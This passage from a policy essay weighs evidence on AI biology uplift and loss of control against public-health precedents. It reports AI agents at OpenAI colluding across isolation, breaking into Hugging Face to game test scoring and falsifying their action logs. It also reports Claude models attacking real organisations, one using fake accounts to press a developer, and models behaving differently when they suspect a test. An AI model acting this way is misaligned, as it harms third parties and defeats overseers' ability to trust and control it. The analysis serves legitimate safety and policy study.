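In the other public laboratory pilot, by contrast, the group with AI did better. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*) gave a harmless three-day task to ten staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a biology laboratory. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT had no effect, chance would still produce a result at least this favourable to it about a quarter of the time. The researchers also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the difference harder to interpret.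 They argued that uplift studies should focus on recording where and how AI helps, because people vary too much for small trials to produce statistically significant results.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Professional scientists seem to face a similar limit. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

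Beginners also struggle to get useful information from a model. They may spend a week following a bad answer that an expert could recognise and fix by asking a better question. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. But people who used AI more were not clearly more successful, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed much.

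A third explanation is that the advice was wrong. During early tests at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported on a review of the Active Site participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task, the only one on which the AI group did worse.

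The original study had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded (21%), which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could work, and 12 of those succeeded (41%). The people who planned correctly may also have been more skilful, so the others would probably have succeeded less than 41% of the time with better advice. Still, many failures began with planning on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that caused them.

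This affects how long the trial's result stays reassuring. Better models might help only slowly if the main problem was poor practical skill, but if it was bad advice, the result may already be out of date. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak defence in any case, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their organisation, SecureBio, works on preventing biological threats and took part in both the computer-based study and the reanalysis.

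### From paid volunteers to attackers

The Active Site trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did separate tasks instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. An attacker would also have to obtain supplies without attracting attention, and then turn a virus into a weapon.

Other features made success harder. Participants earned an hourly wage plus a bonus for completing the protocol, and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. An attacker might work for years and consult anyone willing to answer. Because these differences apply to both groups, their effect on the overall success rate is clearer than their effect on the benefit from AI. But that benefit could also change if a determined person spent months learning to use the models well.

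The choice of novices is a larger problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help but still lack practical skills, while organised groups can pool the skills and equipment to use that information. State programmes may gain proportionally less because they already know so much, though even a modest improvement could matter more for them. The review also warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer and laboratory studies.

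Novices far outnumber trained biologists, so even a small chance of success per novice could add up. But people with some training can put good advice to use sooner. A trial of novices could therefore keep finding little benefit after AI had begun to help the people most able to do harm. Reports of misuse also point towards trained users. In September 2026, Anthropic published case studies of scientific researchers misusing its models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described this as weapons development, but according to a passage quoted by the broadcaster WDBO, the research could lead to better vaccines or make a pathogen more dangerous.

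Nobody can measure how far success in the trial predicts a real attack, so experts have to estimate it. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. Asked to suppose that a future trial found AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, they put the risk at 0.7%. These forecasts at least make the assumed link explicit. But virologists, who know the laboratory work best, had made the worst forecasts of the trial's results, expecting 30% of the internet group to finish.

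### Models that change faster than trials

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to an account by a researcher who helped run it, published by the AI evaluation group METR. The results appeared six months after the last session. The researcher proposed running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests companies run on each new model are a good guide to real performance. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is small for the industry, but it took four people more than a year. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had seats on its advisory board but did not control the design.

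Newer trials have not yet filled the gap. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection reported a small study in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either its new Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the results were not statistically significant and that laboratory trials were at an early stage. The study's question was also narrower than Active Site's. Comparing the two models can show whether releasing the new one adds to the danger, but it would find no difference if both were equally dangerous.

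Most of the recent evidence comes from tests of the models alone. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, found OpenAI's newest model highly capable in biology but not distinctly more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic went further in its *System Card* (2026) for its September models, judging "with some uncertainty" that they could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

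### Adding protections without an answer

In May 2025, before the Active Site trial had begun, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. The company's policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold of dangerous ability, or when the company cannot show that the model is well below it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but "we can't rule it out."

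Anthropic added filters that check users' requests and the model's replies in real time, and block a narrow range of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also offered rewards to people who found ways around the filters, and tightened security to stop anyone stealing the model. It said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not reached the threshold.

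OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 when it launched ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a public post that releasing it without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

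Governments also acted before anyone had settled whether AI helps people with dangerous biology. American and British government institutes tested models before release under voluntary agreements. Anthropic noted that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Binding laws on frontier models came later. Screening can stop a dangerous order whether or not the customer had help from AI, so its value depends less on the results of the uplift studies.

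### Is "we cannot rule it out" a good enough reason?

The best argument for acting early is that missing a real hazard would do far more harm than acting needlessly. If the harm from missing it (L) would be a thousand times the harm from acting needlessly (C), acting is justified once the probability of a real hazard exceeds C / (C + L), or about 0.1%. A company can also loosen a filter within days, but nobody can recall a released virus. Safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger will not have them ready, as METR pointed out in its account.

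The research group Epoch AI found that companies' tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, and that the tests left out important physical obstacles. But because the tests did make the danger plausible, it thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified.

Critics can fairly object that no trial can rule out a small effect, so a rule that requires protection until someone excludes the risk could keep restrictions in place indefinitely, however many trials fail to find an effect. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubled that rate, and about 6,000 to detect an increase of a fifth. Active Site's trial had fewer than 80 in each group. Companies could reduce this problem by announcing in advance which results would lead them to tighten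 or relax their safeguards.

L should also include only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If an attacker can switch to an equally capable model without filters, one company's safeguards prevent little harm. That is a good reason for common rules, but uncertain evidence makes them hard to obtain. Anthropic has described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests, so it cannot argue that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. The company acknowledged that such evidence makes a weak case for industry-wide action.

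Biologists bear much of the cost C, because filters block legitimate questions about diseases and treatments. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, while still barring work such as virology. The company now offers its most capable model in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This lowers C for legitimate scientists, but it relies on vetting to exclude trained people who would misuse the model, since they could do the most harm with its help.

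Precautions also give no protection where they are switched off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters were off for all traffic through the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The public trials provide little evidence of how much filters help, even where filters are running. Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of their AI users gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, but the absence of such signs is weak evidence, and few participants used Opus 4, the model with the new protections. Active Site tested models without filters, which was the right choice for measuring what the models could do. A repeat of that trial could add a third group using the public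 versions, with the filters on. If the unfiltered group did better than people with only the internet and the filtered group did not, the researchers would have direct evidence that the protections work. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so a third group would add relatively little to the total.

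## Loss of control over advanced AI: no safe full-scale test and no past cases to count

Active Site could swap a dangerous virus for a harmless one and still learn how well beginners work in a laboratory. A harmless stand-in for an AI system that escapes human control is harder to find. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and a model can learn to pursue a goal they didn't intend, such as a high score instead of honest work. Researchers call this misalignment. In a weak model it is mostly a nuisance. A very capable model might hide what it was doing, copy itself to other computers or gain control of money and infrastructure, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the system off.

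A direct test would mean releasing a capable system that might be misaligned, giving it real resources and seeing whether people could regain control. If they could not, nobody could end the experiment. There are no past cases to study either, because no AI system has permanently escaped human control.

Researchers cannot safely run a full-scale test of losing control over advanced AI, and they have no past cases to count. They therefore test models in simulated settings and investigate real incidents in which a model exceeded its instructions. Outside reviewers also check companies' own assessments of the risk.

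### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running commands on a computer. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

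Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these events. Faults in the test had made some tasks impossible, and the agents with those tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scoring program pass them anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched ways to alter the records of their actions, because they wrongly believed the program would check those records for cheating. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

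The agents ignored the limits of their task, cooperated without permission and tampered with evidence, all of which a loss of control would probably involve. Their apparent aim was only a passing score, which suggests that a system could be dangerous without being hostile towards people.

The investigators had more than a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and described these as often unreliable. They studied what the agents under investigation were trying to do, not how OpenAI's training had produced such agents. The Decoder reported METR's view that a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and that this could take weeks or months.

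### Anthropic corrects its first explanation

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its break-in, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic found a fourth in August. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

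Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. About six weeks later, it withdrew that explanation and instead blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task and "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

Researchers gathered part of the evidence by restarting Claude Mythos 5, the model that had behaved worst, from points midway through its record and changing the information it saw. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Epidemiologists can never rerun a patient's life with one fact changed. Because researchers could do this with the model, they have unusually good evidence that its stated belief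 that it was in a simulation did not drive its behaviour.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real, but it kept going in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

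Anthropic could not trace the behaviour to a single cause in training, and its tests before release had not shown misalignment this severe. It found that each incident involved one model working alone, that none of the models tried to conceal its actions, and that all of them were still attempting the assigned exercise. It also believed proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. These are a company's findings about its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

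A separate incident occurred during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

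The failure rate varies enormously between settings:

| Setting | Model | Runs with harmful or unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Past exercises in Anthropic's first search | Several | 6 of about 141,000 |
| UK test with internet access | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Anthropic's simulated exercise with no permitted solution | Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| Similar simulations | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |

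These rows count somewhat different behaviour, but differences in definition alone are very unlikely to explain a gap between 0.004% and 80%. The situation a model faces seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Many of OpenAI's agents were also given impossible tasks. A model that behaves well on thousands of solvable tasks may therefore behave quite differently on one it cannot solve.

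### How much can 1,000 clean runs rule out?

Suppose that a model fails in a share p of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

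| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A company that tests a model 1,000 times without a failure can rule out a failure rate well above 0.3%, but not one of 0.2%. To be confident of at most one failure in a given number of uses, it needs about three times that many tests without a failure. That is impractical for a model with millions of users, and even one failure might be unacceptable if the damage is irreversible.

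Even these limits are too low if the runs are not independent. If the 1,000 runs are 50 scenarios repeated 20 times each, and the scenario largely determines what the model does, the company has about 50 independent results. The upper limit is then 6% of scenarios, not 0.3% of runs. Testing agents one at a time would also have missed the behaviour at Hugging Face that depended on hundreds of them sharing discoveries.

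### When a model suspects a test

The rule of three also applies only if the model behaves in tests as it would in use. Models sometimes notice signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They may then behave differently, as drivers do near a speed camera they have spotted, which would make the test results poor evidence of their behavior in use.

Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share s of runs and always behaves well when it does. In real use it suspects nothing and fails at rate p. It will then fail in only (1 − s)p of the test runs, and the upper limit on its failure rate in use becomes

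p = 3 / [n(1 − s)].

With 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3% if the model never suspects a test, 3% if it suspects a test in 90% of runs, and 30% if it does so in 99%. If it always recognises a test, even a million clean runs set no limit.

This is the worst case, since a model that suspects a test may still behave as it always does. Researchers could also discard runs in which the model mentions a test, but models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour. For the same reason, the newer Claude models' lower failure rates could be due to better training or to greater awareness of testing, and according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about which.

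A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated can also behave worse than it would in real use. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, and might have behaved better on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing while breaking into real systems, so such a statement is not a reliable sign that a model would behave differently in a real environment.

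Evidence from ordinary use doesn't have this problem. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, gives weeks of public use without a major incident as one reason for confidence. But such evidence helps only with failures that people would notice quickly, so, like a one-year trial of e-cigarettes, it could miss harm that takes longer to appear.

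### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

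Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Four kinds of evidence support the last claim, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Each on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all fail for the same reason, a worry the American panel on needle exchange also had about combining weak studies. If models could recognise tests, the results might have misled Anthropic about several generations at once, and the company lists underestimated evaluation awareness among the report's limitations.

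METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

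A guideline panel would call this a low estimate with low certainty. The estimate may also go out of date quickly, because the limited ability of current models protects people only until a company trains a more capable one.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outside readers had probably been too reassured.

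Anthropic has since given METR access to internal systems similar to an employee's. Abdullahi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that this raises its own questions about independence. Greater access has not always meant more public evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from AI speeding up AI research was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but it leaves readers to trust METR's judgement without being able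 to check it.

METR also depends on companies' willingness to invite it to investigate. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It acknowledged that fear of discouraging future invitations had affected its decisions about drafting and redactions, but stood by its conclusions.

### Laws that gather evidence

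Legislatures can require some of this disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers of frontier models publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so a company may worry less about the fine than about the embarrassment of missing the deadline.

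An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Auditors can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but it is much harder to check whether those procedures make a model safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, adds that companies do not yet make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify.

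The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. But some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the exemption is badly placed, because the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during testing and are some of the best evidence of how agents fail.

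California has also sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in November. A court could impose penalties without deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

### Amodei's plan to buy time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to slow development so that safety research can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the general case in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation:

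- Companies would have to assess their models' risks.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies, with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
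- Governments could block training that they judged too risky.

The 2026 incidents give some idea of what such a wait could achieve. METR published its Hugging Face findings about six weeks after the attack, and Anthropic took about as long to correct its first account, so sixty days would have been enough for both. It would be too short for a slow study like the laboratory trial of AI help with biology, or for much retraining and retesting if the evaluators found a serious fault. The wait is also useful only if bad findings have consequences, so a law should specify which results would extend it.

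Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported voluntarily slowing part of their training after the incidents, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a further delay at Anthropic. But Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits. Concern about rivals also counts against a 90-day wait, but less strongly, since a short delay gives up less of a lead.

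### Is the proposal self-serving, or the danger speculative?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, for example by keeping out competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had responded to the September essay by agreeing that regulation was necessary but objecting to the industry policing itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

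Anthropic does have an interest in the plan, because the leader may keep its lead if every company slows down equally. But some details fit the charge of self-interest poorly, since evaluators inside the company and a wait after each big advance would burden the leading developers most. An earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress is better evidence for the charge, because it would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it overrode so much that it was not clearly better than no bill. Amodei has replied that Anthropic supported California's law and accepted costly restrictions on its own models. Legislators can avoid relying on either side's account of its motives by keeping state laws in force and letting an independent body choose the evaluators.

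Critics have also accused Anthropic of hype and "doomerism", as Amodei acknowledged in September. They can reasonably point out that nobody has observed a catastrophic loss of control. The agents in the 2026 incidents were pursuing assigned tasks or test scores, and better isolation would have stopped at least Anthropic's four break-ins. None of the published findings shows a model trying to take lasting control from people.

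But the incidents make some earlier steps in the argument less speculative. Before 2026, a sceptic could doubt that agents would attack outside companies without instructions, or that hundreds of them would coordinate to cheat on a test. No one has yet tested whether a more capable system would resist correction and succeed. The lack of past disasters is weak evidence about that, since METR thought the current risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

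Because the possible loss is so large, a rule that weighs the harm of a needless precaution against the harm of a missed hazard would justify acting on even a very small probability. But nobody can measure that probability, and the same rule could justify almost any restriction if the imagined loss were large enough. The objection is therefore strongest against a long general pause, which would delay medical and economic benefits for everyone. It is weak against incident reporting and properly isolated tests, which are far less burdensome and would be worth having even if AI agents never did anything worse than they did in 2026.

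## Which public-health methods carry over to AI policy

Limits on which models companies may build or sell cost more than incident reporting or properly isolated tests, and opponents often object that governments lack the evidence to justify them. Health officials have faced the same objection for decades, and some of their answers would also work for AI.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

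In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of frontier models to write and follow safety plans. Newsom wanted rules based on empirical evidence, and several members of Congress had objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answered that such a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect certain risks.

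Their main reason is that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose about their own systems, researchers mostly study harms that are easy to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. Those nine flights could not rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 28%, according to the formula used for clean test runs of AI models, (1 − p)⁹ = 0.05.

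Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules can, for example, require developers to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence. They list 15 process rules. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they checked fully required independent risk assessments.

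Process rules also impose a fairly small burden, so even a small probability of danger can justify them. But a weak process rule can take the place of a stronger one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that cigarette makers lobbied for the one-line health warning that US packets carried from 1966, and that weak federal rules then overrode stronger state efforts.

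The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, treats modelling and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. Its example is that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. Modelling deserves this trust when it is based on measured relationships. The forecast of the effects of Scotland's minimum alcohol price used data on prices, drinking and disease, but no comparable data link an AI model's test scores to the chance of losing control of it.

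Historical comparison is subject to selection bias. Bommasani and colleagues draw lessons from tobacco and fossil fuels, which are famous partly because the early warnings were right. Low-tar cigarettes are a useful counterexample because officials acted on a reasonable theory but may have discouraged people from quitting.

Casper and colleagues also criticised seventeen researchers who had called in 2024 for a high standard of evidence before governments made major commitments. The seventeen's proposed milestones were vague, and five of them had not disclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. In July 2025 the seventeen and three others made more specific proposals. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies publish more about their safety practices, track harms after release and protect good-faith outside researchers from legal action. Most of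 these are process rules, so the two groups disagree less than readers might expect from their slogans.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. The report also gives an example of how pre-release tests can miss a problem. Language models that researchers had trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

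AI policy has no established equivalent of GRADE, the system that health panels use to rate evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that the field also lacks a proper way to form scientific consensus. GRADE's logic would carry over well. A panel could lower its rating of the Active Site laboratory trial because it tested novices, not trained biologists, and used models that are now outdated. The panel could still strongly recommend a cheap precaution, as WHO did with naloxone.

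### What the sceptics fear

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticize precautionary rules in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it anticipates harm that nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also expect restrictions to escalate, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones and a government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to control more and more research. Earlier US limits on encryption software, which officials defended as a way to stop criminals, were a mistake of this kind. The government eventually dropped them, and encryption made online banking possible.

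They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find their security flaws. Both measures would help even if AI turned out not to be the main threat. The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World's Next Tech Revolution* adds that delay can also cause deaths, for instance by slowing the arrival of self-driving cars and health tools.

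These are good reasons to start on resilience now, but weaker reasons to reject every restriction, because resilience takes time to build and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little so far. They also accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that anyone can separate out "speculative" risks and give them low priority. The break-in at Hugging Face supports that objection, because such an attack was speculative until July 2026.

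### The cases compared

| Case | Why no decisive trial | Best evidence | Decision | Evaluation | Who held the data | Can it be undone? | Political outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin and Reye's syndrome | Would expose sick children to a suspected harm | Case-control studies | Compulsory US label, 1986 | National case counts | Hospitals, health agencies | Label yes, deaths no | Four years from petition to label |
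| Needle exchange | Would withhold clean needles | Syringe tests, hepatitis counts | US kept its funding ban, 1998 | Later natural experiments | Researchers, health departments | Programme yes, HIV no | Officials accepted the evidence but withheld the money |
| Insite | Would turn away people at risk of overdose | Client cohort, local deaths | Three-year exemption, 2003 | A condition of opening | Researchers, coroners | Site yes, deaths no | Minister resisted, court kept it open |
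| Low-tar cigarettes | Cancer takes decades | Machine-measured tar | Officials favoured lower tar | Cohort studies, decades later | Tobacco companies had the best data | Advice yes, cancer no | Lawsuits exposed industry deception |
| E-cigarettes | Disease may take decades | Quitting trials, expert scores, youth surveys | Britain encouraged smokers to switch, Australia restricted sales | Continuing | Researchers, companies | Rules yes, disease perhaps not | Countries chose different policies |
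| Scottish alcohol price | One price for the whole country | Computer model | Law with a six-year expiry | Comparison with England | Mainly public agencies | Yes | Parliament renewed it |
| Australian age limit | One national start date | Mostly correlations | Law without an expiry | Two-year survey | Platforms, families | Yes | Tougher enforcement before full results |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Would endanger vulnerable people | Case reports, health records, trials of milder outcomes | California required crisis procedures | Referral counts from 2027 | Companies have chats, hospitals have records | Software yes, deaths no | Laws and lawsuits before proof |
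| AI and biology | Would teach dangerous skills | Trials with harmless materials | Companies added filters | Trials slower than new models | Companies, research groups | Filters yes, a released virus no | Voluntary steps before binding laws |
| Loss of control | Nobody could end a failed test | Simulations, real incidents | Disclosure laws, voluntary delays | Outside reviews, mostly by invitation | AI companies | Possibly not | Dispute over slowing development |

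In most of the health cases, public bodies or independent researchers held the important records, so critics could check official claims. Low-tar cigarettes were the main exception, because the companies kept their tests of real smokers secret. The AI cases look more like low-tar cigarettes in this respect, although AI companies have voluntarily disclosed some embarrassing findings.

Many of the harms are permanent, but governments can undo most of the measures, which favours acting early when a measure is cheap. However, a government can also abandon a good measure as easily as a bad one.

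### Testing a distress safeguard for minors

The 1995 needle-exchange panel asked what else must be true if a programme works, and that method transfers well to AI. Suppose a law requires chatbots to recognise signs of suicidal thinking in minors, avoid harmful replies and offer a crisis line. If the safeguard works, researchers should find the following:

| What must be observed | Rival explanation to exclude | Possible check |
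|---|---|---|
| Most minors have the safeguard | Many use accounts with an adult's age | Compare account ages with an outside survey |
| The chatbot recognises distress late in long conversations | The test conversations were short or obvious | Have clinicians judge a random sample of real ones |
| Harmful replies become rarer | A new model arrived in the same week | Give the same model to users with and without the safeguard |
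| More minors contact the crisis line | A news story or school campaign prompted them | Compare groups that got the safeguard at different dates |
| Fewer minors have repeated crises in their chats | They hide their distress or use another chatbot | Ask a random sample confidentially |
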